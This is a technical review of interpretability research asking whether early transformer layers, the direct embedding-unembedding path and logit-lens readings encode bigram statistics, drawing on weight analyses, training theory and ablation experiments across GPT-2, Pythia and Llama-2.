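"&amp" is the HTML code for an ampersand, so "amp" is a very likely token after "&" in web text. The score of this pair rose gradually and then levelled off, while the score of "make sure" was still rising at the end. "VENT thanks" is left over from the random starting weights, and it still ranked fifth after 442 billion tokens of training. This fits the gradient derived earlier, in which the push on a score is proportional to the frequency of the current token, so a rare fragment like "VENT" gets few corrections.

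The pair "at least" is the most informative case. Other pairs overtook it, but its own score also fell after rising to a very high level early on. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned more about the range of words that can follow "at". But "at" is one of the most common words in English, and the model had already processed 442 billion tokens by the first of these checkpoints, so it would be surprising if it still had much to learn about that range.

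Another possibility is that other parts of the model took over some of the prediction, leaving the direct path as the residual that Elhage and colleagues describe. If an MLP or an attention head learned to predict "least" after "at", the direct path's score for the pair could fall without making the model's prediction worse. The fraction of "at" tokens followed by "least" in the training text presumably did not fall between 100,000 and 555,000 steps, so a score that simply approached log P(b | a) would not be expected to fall either. But the score could also have overshot early in training and come back down, or become less accurate for "at" as the limited width went to other pairs. Tracking the scores of the MLP paths and the full model's predictions for "at least" at the same checkpoints would help separate these explanations.

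The final list is another reason to doubt that the scores are plain bigram probabilities. Four of the ten pairs at step 555,000 are "its own", "their own", "his own" and "your own". "Own" is strongly associated with these words, but it follows them only a small fraction of the time. Few such pairs would be near the top of a list ranked by corpus probability, but a list ranked by association could well have more.

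Chen and colleagues use two measures to show that the tables improve with training. The first is the share of the final model's top 1,000 pairs that a checkpoint already has in its own top 1,000. This share kept growing steadily after about 50,000 steps, when the training loss had almost stopped falling. However, it measures how closely a checkpoint matches the final model, not how closely either matches the corpus. The second measure adds up the direct path's probabilities for 1,000 top pairs, weighting each pair by how often its first token occurs in the training text. This total also rose, but the formula does not include the corpus probability of the second token given the first, so a path that was far too confident about these pairs would score higher than an accurate one.

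### How the statistics enter the weights

The tables show what the weights contain at a given step but not why bigrams appear there so early. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* derives an explanation using a simplified transformer with attention layers but no MLPs or normalisation. Each token enters this model as a one-hot vector the length of the vocabulary instead of a shorter embedding. The model's output matrix therefore replaces the whole product W_U W_E, and its rank is not limited by an embedding dimension.

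Suppose all the weights start at zero. The model then gives every token the same probability, 1/V, where V is the size of the vocabulary. Putting this probability into the zero-layer gradient from the previous section gives the change in the score of b at a after one step with learning rate η:

η P(a) [P(b | a) − 1/V]

The paper calls the matrix of these values, without η, the bigram mapping. Subtracting 1/V shifts all the scores for one current token by the same amount, so after a single step the possible next tokens after "Barack" are already ranked exactly by their bigram probabilities. The differences between the scores are still tiny, so the predicted probabilities are almost uniform.

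Common tokens get much larger scores. Suppose "Barack" makes up 0.01% of the text and is followed by "Obama" 80% of the time, while "of" makes up 2.5% and is followed by "the" 20% of the time. The first step raises the score for "Obama" after "Barack" by about 0.00008 η and the score for "the" after "of" by about 0.005 η, roughly 60 times as much, even though "Obama" is the more predictable continuation.

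The model learns bigrams first because the other weights can't change until the output matrix has. The gradient for the value matrices contains the output matrix, which is zero at the first step, so the value matrices first change at the second step. The gradient for the attention weights contains both the output and the value matrices, so the attention weights first change at the third. After s steps, the output matrix is approximately sη times the bigram mapping, and the leading terms for the value and attention weights are proportional to η² and η⁴, respectively.

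Those later terms involve two other statistics. The interchangeability mapping measures whether two tokens tend to follow the same tokens, as "happy" and "sad" do. The context mapping measures how often one token appears anywhere before another in a text, such as "pond" before "fish". The value matrices combine the context and bigram mappings, and the attention weights use all three mappings, since the interchangeability mapping is the bigram mapping multiplied by its own transpose. Attention can therefore also carry bigram statistics, though combined with information from the context.

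For a three-layer model with sequences of 200 tokens and a learning rate of 0.005, the theorem guarantees the approximation for only five training steps, but it lasted far longer in experiments. The researchers trained such a model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. Over 100 passes through the data, or about 3,200 steps, the cosine similarity between the output matrix and the bigram mapping never fell below 0.998. With a learning rate ten times higher, the cosine similarities for all the weights stayed above 0.9 for 30 passes and above 0.7 for 100. By then the loss had fallen from 8.00, the value for uniform guessing over 3,000 words, to 5.35. A loss of 5.35 is equivalent to guessing among about 210 equally likely words, so the model was still at an early stage of learning when this run ended.

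The researchers then removed from each matrix the part that matched its predicted leading term. Removing it from the output matrix raised the loss from 5.35 to 8.29, slightly worse than uniform guessing. Removing it from a single value matrix raised the loss to between 6.19 and 6.53, and removing it from a single layer's attention weights never raised the loss above 5.37. The output matrix matters most, but this result does not isolate the effect of the direct path, because the same matrix also converts everything the attention layers add into logits.

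It is unclear how much of this carries over to real models. They have narrower embeddings and MLPs, and their developers usually train them with optimisers that rescale each weight's gradient, which would probably weaken the advantage of common tokens. The paper compares its theory with Pythia-1.4B, an untied model from 2023. The researchers ran the model on one token at a time, so the comparison uses activations as well as weights. They checked whether tokens that the theory treats as similar also had similar vectors after each layer. The agreement was very strong early in training and weakened by step 512, starting with the earlier layers. Pythia's full training run has 143,000 steps, so the comparison covers less than the first 0.5% of training. It also used the predicted value matrix instead of the bigram mapping, and never multiplied the vectors by the unembedding. The results support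 the general theory but don't show whether Pythia's W_U W_E resembles a bigram table.

Older studies of model behaviour found a similar order. In 2022, Chang and Bergen reported that language models' predictions first approach the unigram distribution, which gives each token its overall frequency regardless of context, and then the bigram distribution. This makes sense if the frequency term is easier to learn, since every position in the text pushes it in the same direction. In 2024, Hoogland and colleagues divided the training of a small attention-only transformer into stages. By the end of the first, after about 900 steps, the cross-entropy between the model's predictions and the corpus bigrams was within 0.3 nats of its lowest possible value. Both studies measured the output of the whole model, which could make bigram predictions through any of its paths.

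### From a path's scores to an actual activation

Multiplying the weight matrices along a path gives the scores that the path would contribute on its own. Once the layers have added their outputs to the residual stream, those scores are only part of a logit-lens reading.

Chen and colleagues accept that the remainder can be large for bigram tables. When they applied jets to specific sentences in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, the paths together usually gave logits with a cosine similarity between 0.85 and 1 to the model's own. Those expansions included the contribution of every block in context, so the figures do not show how accurate the bigram tables are. They defend the tables by arguing that a path can be a meaningful part of the computation even if it explains little of the output, much as one frequency can be a real part of a sound. This argument is reasonable if the question is what the path contains,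 but it does not help determine how much the path contributes to a particular activation.

They also made tables for attention heads in OLMo's first layer, using pairs of input tokens. The table for head 30 showed a clear and sensible pattern, with the head favouring continuations of phrases such as "into account". But when they removed the head from the running model, the logit of the continuation they tested fell by only 0.0001. They suggest that other components may do the same job, and that their tables cover only some of the paths through each head.

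Chen and colleagues' comparison of Llama-2-7B with its chat version has a related weakness. They added up the probabilities of a list of toxic word pairs in the bigram tables and found that chat training reduced the total by only 2%, from 0.03445 to 0.03377. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, the score fell from 21.25 to 0. Difficult prompts still produced toxic text 84% of the time, compared with 88% before chat training, and they conclude that the training hid the toxic associations without removing them. The results on difficult prompts support that conclusion, but the bigram tables add little support. The tables leave out attention, so if chat training mainly changed how the model responds to context, they would hardly change whether or not the model could still produce toxic text.

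## Evidence from activations: what the logit lens shows in early layers

Nostalgebraist's 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*, gives readings from real text, mainly for the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers. Before the first layer, the reading puts close to all the probability on the current token, as expected from the theory for tied weights. GPT-2's direct path on its own mostly returns "Barack" at "Barack", so if a collocate such as "Obama" ranks first in a later reading, the layers must have contributed to that.

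After the first layer, other tokens replace the current token as the top guess. The guesses "million" after "175" and "oreceptor" after "aut" (as in "autoreceptor") fit the last token but don't reflect the rest of the text, as a bigram account predicts. Similarly, the guess after the "3" in "GPT-3" is "000", which fits a number but not a model name.

The guesses after "an" fit a bigram account less well. "Enormous" is plausible, but English writers almost never put "massive" after "an", so a table of bigram probabilities would rank it very low. "Massive" may have scored well because its vector resembles that of "enormous", or because the context had already had some effect. A bigram account also doesn't explain odd tokens like "Garland". Nostalgebraist estimated that these were as common as sensible guesses, but the estimate is rough because the post gives no counts.

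Nostalgebraist also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the final prediction and each reading. It started well above 30, fell sharply after the first layer and then declined more smoothly. A flat reading, with the same probability for all 50,257 tokens, would have a divergence of at most log 50,257, or about 10.8 nats. Most of the sharp fall could therefore happen because the reading no longer puts nearly all its probability on the current token, even if the first layer does not yet produce anything like a next-token prediction. However, nostalgebraist saw the same pattern with other metrics.

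The commas in the passage provide a rough test of whether the readings depend only on the current token. If they did, every comma would give the same readings, apart from the effect of its position vector. But the rank of the comma token changed across the layers in very different ways at the first, second and third commas, so context or position affects the readings at some depth. The post does not identify the layer where the difference begins.

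The correct word appeared late when only the context could supply it. One test text contained "when people say plasma" and later repeated "when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" again, but the word ranked first only in the very last layers. In another text, which repeated itself verbatim many times, the repetition affected the readings only in the upper half of the network. Both results are consistent with early readings that depend on the current token alone, but also with early activations that contain contextual information in a form the unembedding cannot decode.

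### What each source predicts

The four candidate sources predict different changes when one edits the text.

| Source | Top tokens at "Barack" | After a change to the earlier text | After replacing "Barack" with "Hong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram statistics | "Obama" | the same | "Kong" |
| Current token | "Barack" and variants such as "barack" | the same | "Hong" and its variants |
| Token frequency | "the", "of", commas | the same | the same |
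| Mismatched coordinates | rare tokens with no link to "Barack" | possibly other unrelated tokens | other unrelated tokens |

Changing the earlier text shows whether context affects the readings, but it can't distinguish the effects of bigram statistics, the current token and token frequency, because none of them depends on the earlier text. Replacing the current token isolates the part due to frequency, which stays the same. Comparing the readings with corpus counts is necessary to separate collocates from tokens that merely resemble the current one. Reversing a token pair also helps. If "Obama" ranks high at "Barack" only because their vectors are similar, "Barack" should also rank high at "Obama", even though it rarely follows "Obama" in text.

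The mismatched-coordinates explanation is harder to test this way, since almost any odd reading would fit it. The tokeniser can also cause odd readings. *The Latin Substrate* notes that newer tokenisers, such as Llama-3's, split the characters of Devanagari (the script used for Hindi) into byte-level pieces, which makes the lens output fragmented and hard to read.

### Accuracy by layer in GPT-2 Small

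In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) measured the logit lens's accuracy at every layer of GPT-2 Small on 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text. Accuracy here appears to mean how often the lens's top token was the actual next token, since even the final layer scores only 39.0%. Balogh numbers the model's 12 layers from 0, so "layer 0" is the first layer.

| Reading taken after | Accuracy | Gain (percentage points) |
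|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | – |
| Layer 0 | 3.0% | 2.3 |
| Layer 1 | 3.9% | 0.9 |
| Layer 2 | 3.9% | 0.0 |
| Layer 3 | 5.0% | 1.1 |
| Layer 4 | 5.9% | 0.9 |
| Layer 5 | 8.6% | 2.7 |
| Layer 6 | 10.8% | 2.2 |
| Layer 7 | 17.0% | 6.2 |
| Layer 8 | 22.7% | 5.7 |
| Layer 9 | 29.5% | 6.8 |
| Layer 10 | 34.4% | 4.9 |
| Layer 11 | 39.0% | 4.6 |

The 0.7% at the embedding is expected with tied weights, because a reading that always gave the current token would be right only where the text immediately repeats a token.

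After layer 0, the readings are right 3.0% of the time, about 1,500 times the rate for random guesses from GPT-2's vocabulary (about 0.002%). They would not do so well if mismatched coordinates had made them all meaningless.

But 3.0% is very low for a bigram table. Let b* be the most common token in the text. A perfect bigram table always guesses the most likely token after the current one, so its accuracy is

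Σ_a P(a) max_b P(b | a) ≥ Σ_a P(a) P(b* | a) = P(b*)

It therefore does at least as well as guessing b* everywhere. According to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, the ten most frequent tokens make up 23–25% of English Wikipedia, depending on the tokeniser, so the most frequent one must account for at least 2.3%, and probably much more. The readings after layer 0 are therefore at best slightly more accurate than guessing one common token at every position. They may contain some bigram statistics, but their top tokens are mostly not those of a good bigram table.

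The readings are probably not constant guesses either. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found that frequent tokens were a minority of the top-ranked tokens in early readings, in the models it tested with the plain lens. If GPT-2 Small is similar, "the" and commas account for only some of the correct readings, and strong pairs such as names and split words could account for many of the others.

Accuracy measures bigram content only indirectly. A prediction of "Obama" after "Barack" can be correct whether it comes from bigram statistics or from the context. If the text continues "Barack and Michelle", the same prediction counts as wrong, even though it was the best guess from the current token alone.

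### "Abraham" and "Lincoln"

In the easiest of the individual cases Balogh describes, "Abraham" followed by "Lincoln", the prediction settles at layer 0. In two harder cases, "moon" overtakes "planet" only at layer 10, and "second", in a prompt about the speed of light, becomes the top prediction only at layer 11.

A bigram account predicts this order. "Lincoln" often follows "Abraham", so the first MLP could supply it even if attention contributed nothing. Elsewhere in the paper, the prompts for "moon" and "second" end in "the" and "per". Many words can follow either, so the model needs the earlier context to predict the right one.

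The example can't establish that early readings generally show collocates. Balogh chose it to illustrate an easy prediction, and the paper does not report how many other fixed pairs settle at layer 0 or how many fail to. It also does not specify whether this reading came from the plain lens or from the tuned lens that Balogh also used. The context could have contributed, since layer 0 includes attention. Testing a passage about the biblical Abraham, where "Lincoln" is a poor guess, would help rule this out. One would also have to check that the reading doesn't give "Lincoln" after other first names.

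Even then, the direct path would not fully explain the prediction. Balogh lists the embedding separately from layer 0, where the prediction settles. With tied weights, the logit-lens reading at the embedding should favour "Abraham", so the first layer probably accounts for most of the rise of "Lincoln" to the top.

### Llama-2 and nearly flat readings

The evidence from Llama-2 is less favourable. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter models on prompts with a single correct next word. One prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives "fleur" (flower) and an opening quotation mark where its translation should go. In other prompts, the model must repeat a word or fill a gap. The researchers used the logit lens to track the probabilities of the correct word and its English equivalent.

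In translation and gap-filling tasks, neither the English nor the Chinese word received noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability rose sharply around the middle, and the Chinese word overtook it near the end. Wendler and colleagues conclude that the logit lens decodes no contextually appropriate token in the first half. They found the same pattern in initial tests of Mistral-7B.

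The early readings do not show the answer on such prompts, but this is weak evidence against bigram statistics. The current token at the measured position is an opening quotation mark. A bigram table would favour whatever usually follows that mark and would give "flower" a very low probability in both English and Chinese. The curves for these two words would therefore stay near zero in the early layers whether the readings contained perfect bigram statistics or noise.

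The entropy of the readings is more informative because it depends on the whole distribution. In the first half of the layers it was about 14 bits, compared with a maximum of about 15 bits (log₂ 32,000) if all of Llama-2's 32,000 tokens were equally likely. At 14 bits, no token can have a probability above about 10%. If "Obama" had a probability of 80% after "Barack", the entropy could not exceed 3.7 bits. No single token dominates after an opening quotation mark, but the bigram distribution there should still be much less even than these readings, because some words start quotations far more often than others.

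So Llama-2's early readings do not match bigram probabilities at this position. The ranking of the tokens could still be meaningful, because the final normalisation can flatten the probabilities without changing their order. This can happen when the residual stream contains a large component nearly perpendicular to all the rows of W_U. The component adds little to any logit but increases the number by which the normalisation divides.

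Wendler and colleagues measured how closely the stream lines up with the unembedding, a quantity they call token energy. If u_t is token t's row of W_U, then

E(h)² = average over t of cos²(h, u_t) / average over s and t of cos²(u_s, u_t)

In the 70-billion-parameter model, E stayed mostly around 20% until layer 70 of 80, then rose to about 30%. They suggest that the first 40 layers build a better representation of the current token, for instance by joining the pieces of a split word, and do not yet directly predict the next one. On this view, any collocates in the early readings would be incidental.

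But token energy was just as low in layers 41 to 70, where the entropy was only 1–2 bits and the lens readily decoded the English word. Low token energy therefore can't explain the flat early readings by itself. Token energy is an average over the whole vocabulary, so it can stay low even when the residual stream points fairly strongly towards a few tokens. In the early layers, the stream doesn't seem to favour any tokens this way.

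The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) argues for a related explanation, that early readings are often gibberish or have high entropy because the stream may be storing information, such as position, that is orthogonal to W_U. This explains high entropy better than it explains gibberish. A component exactly perpendicular to every row of W_U adds nothing to any logit, so it cannot move "Garland" to the top. Llama-2 has no such component, since the rows of its W_U span the whole space. For odd tokens to rank first, the stream must contain something that affects their logits but probably serves another purpose in the model. When the other differences between logits are small, a minor effect of this kind can decide the top token.

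This doesn't contradict the sensible pairs in Llama-2-7B's weight tables, such as "more than", because those were among the highest-scoring pairs in the whole vocabulary. The quotation mark is only one token, and nobody would expect it to be followed consistently by any particular token. Applying the lens at "more" in a range of sentences would show whether the pairs in the weights also appear in early readings.

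### Later measurements

Newer studies have tested more models but have mostly compared early readings with something other than bigrams. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) tested two models that accept speech input and counted a reading as correct if the top three tokens included the model's final top prediction. Kimi-Audio had no correct readings before layer 19. Qwen2.5-Omni reached 40% in the middle layers and rose towards 100% from layer 21 onward. Like Wendler's group, this study took its readings at the end of the prompt. If every query ended with the same token, a bigram reading would have given the same guesses each time and rarely counted as correct.

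*surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) compared the probabilities at each layer of GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa with the words people supplied when asked to complete a text. The correlation typically increased with each layer and was always highest at the last. This suggests that the readings become more like human predictions as the model processes the context, but it does not show what the early readings contain.

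Eye-tracking data provide some evidence that early-layer logit-lens readings are not just noise. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) used the logit lens to calculate each word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability, at different depths. It then measured how much those surprisals improved a statistical model's fit to human reading times. For first-pass gaze duration, the time a reader spends on a word before first looking away, the improvement averaged 16.5 for the first fifth of the layers and 10.4 for the last fifth. For the maze task, in which readers repeatedly choose the word that continues a sentence, the improvement was 1.6 for the first fifth and 31.8 for the last.

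If early readings were random, they should not predict gaze duration so well. The contrast makes sense if early readings contain information about individual words or word pairs and the maze task depends more on context. But people spend less time on common words, so token frequency could produce a similar result without any bigram statistics.

### Comparing readings with corpus bigrams

An appendix to *Bigram Subnetworks* comes closest to a direct test. It sets all the parameters in the layers to zero, leaving only the embeddings, the normalisation and the unembedding. The output is then the same as a logit-lens reading before the first layer. Across the tokens in a sample of web text, the paper correlates the surprisal from this reduced model with the surprisal from corpus bigrams. It does the same for the full model.

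| Model | Embedding and unembedding alone | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.305 | 0.690 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.628 | 0.632 |
| GPT-2 Small (retrained) | 0.680 | 0.680 |

The paper concludes that the embeddings do not reproduce the bigram structure that Elhage and colleagues derived for zero-layer models. Pythia 160M provides the clearest evidence, because its untied weights could in principle have stored a good bigram table.

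Correlations of 0.63 and 0.68 give little support to the bigram account, because the full models use the context and score almost exactly the same. The measure can't distinguish a crude bigram table from a good contextual prediction. Token frequency probably accounts for some of the correlation, because common tokens tend to have low surprisal under both corpus bigrams and any model that has learned which tokens are common. The paper does not report the correlation for frequency alone.

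The GPT-2 result also shows that the measure depends little on the top token. If the retrained version keeps GPT-2's tied weights, its reading before the first layer should usually rank the current token first, which is almost always a bad guess for the next token. Surprisal depends only on the probability given to the token that came next, so a correlation of 0.680 is possible even if the top-ranked token is wrong at nearly every position.

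No published study appears to have made this comparison for plain logit-lens readings after the first layer or any later layer. *Bigram Subnetworks* found that the first layer turns activations towards next-token predictions, but it does not claim that models make intermediate bigram predictions, partly because the plain lens is unreliable in early layers. A useful study would compare the readings with both PMI and bigram probabilities, record the current token's rank, and test each current token in many contexts.

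## Evidence from ablation: which parts of the model make bigram predictions

Pythia 160M's embedding and unembedding matrices do not form a good bigram table by themselves, so if the model makes good bigram predictions, its layers must supply a large part of them. Ablation experiments, in which researchers switch off part of a model and measure what changes, can help to find which weights in the layers are responsible. Researchers can switch off everything except a few weights to test whether those weights are enough for a behaviour, or switch off only those weights to test whether the behaviour depends on them. Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen ran both tests on GPT-2 and Pythia models in *Bigram Subnetworks* (NeurIPS 2025).

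### Searching for a bigram subnetwork

Chang and Bergen froze a trained model's weights and trained a mask over them. Each weight w in the layers gets its own adjustable number m, and the masked model replaces w with

w · sigmoid(m / τ)

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The temperature τ shrinks slightly at every step of the search, which pushes each factor towards 0 or 1, so that in the end the mask either keeps a weight unchanged or removes it. The search minimises

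cross-entropy(corpus bigrams, masked model) + λ · (average value of the mask)

The cross-entropy is lowest when the masked model reproduces the bigram probabilities, and the λ term penalises keeping many weights. When λ was zero, the search usually kept about half the weights, because keeping or removing most of them made little difference.

The mask does not cover the embeddings, the unembeddings or the normalisation parameters. Every subnetwork therefore includes the complete direct path, and the search only determines what the layers add to it.

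In all eight models, the best subnetwork's surprisals correlated with corpus bigram surprisals at above 0.95, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for the full models. The correlation levelled off once the subnetwork had roughly 10 million weights, whether the full model had 70 million parameters or a billion. Much smaller subnetworks had nearly as high a correlation, and Chang and Bergen used these for most of their other tests.

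| Model | Weights kept | Share of the layers' weights | Correlation with bigrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 7,238,986 | 8.5% | 0.953 |
| Pythia 1B | 1,378,087 | 0.17% | 0.959 |
| GPT-2 Small | 904,866 | 1.1% | 0.952 |
| GPT-2 Large | 727,556 | 0.10% | 0.946 |

After the prompt "This is a sentence that", the Pythia 1B subnetwork produced "the most of the most popular in the first time". Most of the pairs of neighbouring words are common in English, but the phrase makes no sense, which is typical of text from a bigram model.

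### The first MLP's share

The first MLP holds more of the kept weights than any other MLP or attention block. Attention's share grew during training and reached 17.9% in the final Pythia 1B model. About two-thirds of that share was in the value and output matrices, which can add bigram scores when a head attends to the current position. The query and key matrices matter less for bigram predictions, which depend only on the current token.

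Chang and Bergen repeated the search on checkpoints from earlier in training. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) cites earlier work in which a model's overall predictions correlated best with bigrams for a while, and then with progressively longer sequences, up to at least five tokens. In Pythia 1B, the subnetworks came closest to bigrams at around step 4,000 of 143,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model did, so the model was still learning bigrams when its output had already begun to diverge from them.

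After that peak, subnetworks needed more weights to match bigram predictions equally well. The estimated correlation for a subnetwork of 500,000 weights fell from 0.949 at step 4,000 to 0.919 at the end of training. Chang and Bergen suggest that the model partly reuses these weights for subtler predictions. If so, the first MLP of a fully trained model does more than look up bigrams, and its contribution to a logit-lens reading may not resemble a bigram table.

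### Subnetworks in random models

A search over hundreds of millions of weights might find bigram predictions that the model never makes. Chang and Bergen checked for this by running the search on models with random weights, without penalising the number of weights kept.

| Model | Fully trained | Fully random | Random layers, trained embeddings and unembeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.964 | 0.787 | 0.965 |
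| Pythia 1B | 0.987 | 0.896 | 0.986 |
| GPT-2 Small (retrained) | 0.987 | 0.759 | 0.974 |

With trained embeddings and unembeddings, subnetworks of random layers correlated with bigram predictions about as well as subnetworks of trained layers. A high correlation is therefore not evidence that training stored bigrams in the layers. Choosing which random weights to keep is a kind of training, and there are about 800 million such choices in Pythia 1B. However, the searches over random layers had far more freedom than the searches that kept 0.17% of the weights, so the sparse subnetworks are somewhat better evidence.

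Trained embeddings and unembeddings clearly help, since random ones gave a lower correlation in every model. They seem to contain information about which tokens follow which, but multiplying the two matrices doesn't bring it out, so something between them has to convert it.

The first MLP also held the largest share of the kept weights at step 0, before any training. Chang and Bergen suggest this may be because gradients are larger in earlier layers. Both the search and ordinary training follow gradients, so both may favour the first MLP. The search might therefore pick the first MLP even if the trained model made many of its bigram predictions elsewhere.

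### Removing the subnetwork

Removing weights is a better test of what the trained model relies on. On 1.2 million held-out tokens, switching off the bigram subnetwork raised the loss drastically, while switching off the same number of random weights, distributed the same way across the blocks, had almost no effect. Without its bigram subnetwork, GPT-2 Large continued "This is a sentence that" with only line breaks, although it had lost just 0.10% of its layers' weights. The intact direct path was not enough to produce even a common bigram such as "that the", though the damaged layers may have overwhelmed its output.

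A random set of weights is a weak comparison, because most weights matter very little. So Chang and Bergen also searched for "optimal subnetworks", using the full model's predictions as the target instead of bigrams. Removing one of these did about as much damage as removing the bigram subnetwork, and sometimes less. The sparsest ones also correlated better with bigrams than with the full model. In Pythia 1B, the optimal subnetwork included 38.0% of the bigram subnetwork's weights, 15.3 times the overlap expected by chance. This partly addresses the worry about the search, because even without a bigram target, it found subnetworks that came close to bigram prediction when it could keep very few weights.

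The removed weights may serve more than bigram predictions. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) found that GPT-2 Small's first MLP was highly important for continuing sequences of numbers and months, and suggests that it may act as a "further embedding". On this view, the first MLP turns each token's vector into a form that later layers can use. Damaging it would leave those layers unable to identify tokens, so predictions from context would fail along with the bigrams. To test this, one could compare how much the loss rises at positions where bigram statistics predict the next token well and at positions where they predict it badly. If the two increases were similar, missing bigram information could not fully explain the damage.

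### Removing the direct path

*Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of one attention head in GPT-2 Small, reports an experiment in which the researchers let the first layer run normally and then subtracted the current token's embedding from the residual stream. This removed the embedding's direct path to the logits and the copy that later layers would have read, but kept whatever the first layer had computed from it. The loss on the first 1,024 positions of 3,000 web documents averaged 3.044, slightly lower than the normal 3.047.

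On average, then, GPT-2 Small's predictions don't benefit from the raw embedding after the first layer. This is less surprising given that GPT-2's tied weights make its direct path favour repeating the current token. The researchers speculate that some later attention heads formed to suppress this repetition. The result may not extend to models with untied weights, whose direct path could hold useful bigram scores. The average could also hide a higher loss on fixed pairs such as "Barack Obama" if the loss fell slightly elsewhere.

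Together with the mask experiments, this suggests that much of the context-free bigram prediction in these models passes through the first MLP. The direct path may then explain little of a logit-lens reading taken after the first layer. This is an inference, because the experiments all measure the model's final output, not the reading. One could test it by removing the embedding's contribution from that reading and counting how many of the top tokens change. Chang and Bergen say their results are consistent with intermediate bigram predictions in the full model, but they do not claim that these occur, because the plain lens could miss them and a trained lens could produce false ones.

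### Bigram predictions in other layers

Some bigram-like predictions come from other MLPs. In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) weakened the MLPs of Pythia 1B by replacing weight matrices with much lower-rank approximations, which keep only each matrix's largest components. The table gives the probabilities of four tokens after "Madrid is located in".

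| Next token | Full model | Truncated model |
|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.499 | 0.027 |
| "a" | 0.069 | 0.002 |
| "Spain" | 0.079 | 0.300 |
| "southern" | 0.023 | 0.044 |

Because probabilities add up to one, the fall of "the" and "a" would have raised "Spain" to about 0.18 if all other tokens had grown in proportion. It actually reached 0.300, so truncation also favoured "Spain" over most of the alternatives. At training step 14,000, in 100 sentences where the right answer was a name from earlier in the text, truncation raised the ratio of that name's probability to that of "the" from 2.3 to 12.3.

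Removing the bigram subnetwork ruined Pythia 1B's text, whereas this truncation weakened the predictions of "the" and "a" and left the contextual answer intact. So some context-free predictions must be separable from the weights the rest of the model depends on. Sharma and colleagues, who introduced the truncation method in 2023, found that it worked best on fairly late MLPs, so these predictions probably do not all come from the first MLP. But "the" is a weak example of a bigram, since a component that raised the probability of the most frequent tokens at every position would produce much the same prediction after "in".

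Chen, Bruna and Bietti also trained small two-layer transformers on artificial sequences. Half the time, a trigger token was followed by a fixed token, which a bigram table could predict. The other half, it was followed by a token that the model had to find earlier in the sequence. When they removed the second MLP from the trained model, the probability of the token from earlier in the sequence rose to about 0.98, so the second MLP had stored the bigram. However, they had fixed the embedding and unembedding matrices at random values, so the direct path could not learn the bigram. The experiment therefore only compares MLPs with attention.

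*Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) reported a different result for a one-layer model with trainable embeddings and a bilinear MLP, which multiplies two linear functions of its input. The embeddings generally learned the clearest bigrams, while the MLP mainly adjusted them to the context. The direct path's contribution may therefore depend on a model's depth. In a deep model, the embeddings also have to provide the input for many layers, which could leave less capacity for bigram scores.

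### The current-to-next-token shift

Chang and Bergen also measured what the first layer does to the activations themselves, which bears more directly on the logit lens. They recorded activations after every layer for 128,000 tokens in context. For each layer ℓ they fitted two linear maps, one back to the input embeddings and one forward to the final layer's activations:

X_ℓ L_in ≈ X_in

X_ℓ L_out ≈ X_out

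A linear map can stretch and turn vectors, and its eigenvalues separate the two effects. For example, a two-dimensional map that doubles every vector's length and turns it by 90 degrees has eigenvalues 2i and −2i. Their size, 2, is the stretch, and their angle from the positive real axis is the turn. The maps for a real model have one eigenvalue per residual stream dimension, and Chang and Bergen took the median angle. A median of 0 means the map does not turn a typical dimension. A large matrix of independent random numbers would have a median angle of about 90 degrees.

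The results for GPT-2 Large show a sharp change at the first layer.

| Median rotation | Before the first layer | After the first layer |
|---|---|---|
| To the input embeddings | 0.0° | 56.2° |
| To the final activations | 70.5° | 46.3° |

The bigram subnetworks reproduced the current-to-next-token shift, though less fully in Pythia 1B. In Pythia 160M's subnetwork, the first layer increased the rotation to the input from 0 to 47.0 degrees and reduced the rotation to the output from 68.5 to 34.5 degrees. Random subnetworks of the same size showed a much smaller effect, so the weights that produce bigram predictions also seem to account for much of the shift.

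After the first layer, GPT-2 Large's activations are only about 10 degrees closer to the output than to the input, and much of the original rotation to the output remains. The logit lens does not correct for that rotation, which may be one reason why early GPT-2 readings mix sensible guesses with tokens like "Garland". A smaller angle also does not mean that the linear map predicts the final activations accurately. Because the final activations reflect the context too, moving closer to them does not necessarily mean moving towards bigrams.

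By other measures, the shift happens much later. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (2026) counted how often each layer's activation decodes to the current token and how often to the token that actually comes next. It also compared the activations with the embeddings of both tokens. The shift came at around layer 17 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B, and at broadly similar depths in other models.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the study scores a reading. An early "Obama" at "Barack" counts as neither a current-token nor a next-token match if the text continues with another word, so the next-token count can stay low even if many early readings are plausible bigrams. The scoring less easily explains why some readings still decode to the current token deep in the network. Gemma 2 uses the same weights for embedding and unembedding, so the current token should rank high as long as its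 embedding makes up a large part of the residual stream. In Gemma-2-2B, early readings therefore more likely come from the current token itself than from bigram statistics.

### Shortening the context

Even where the first layer does turn activations towards the next token, it may use more than the current token to do so. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested how much context early layers use, as part of a series on how language models recall facts. They ran prompts from the Pile, a large text collection, through a model, then cut each prompt down to its last few tokens and ran it again. They compared the two residual streams at the last token, after subtracting the mean activation h̄ over all tokens:

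similarity = cos(h_full − h̄, h_short − h̄)

Without the subtraction, a large component common to all tokens could make any two activations look alike.

Even after the first layer, the activation depends on more than the current token. The last five tokens reproduced it much better than the current token did with only the start-of-text marker before it. Neither five nor ten tokens usually gave a near-perfect match, so text further back also has some influence.

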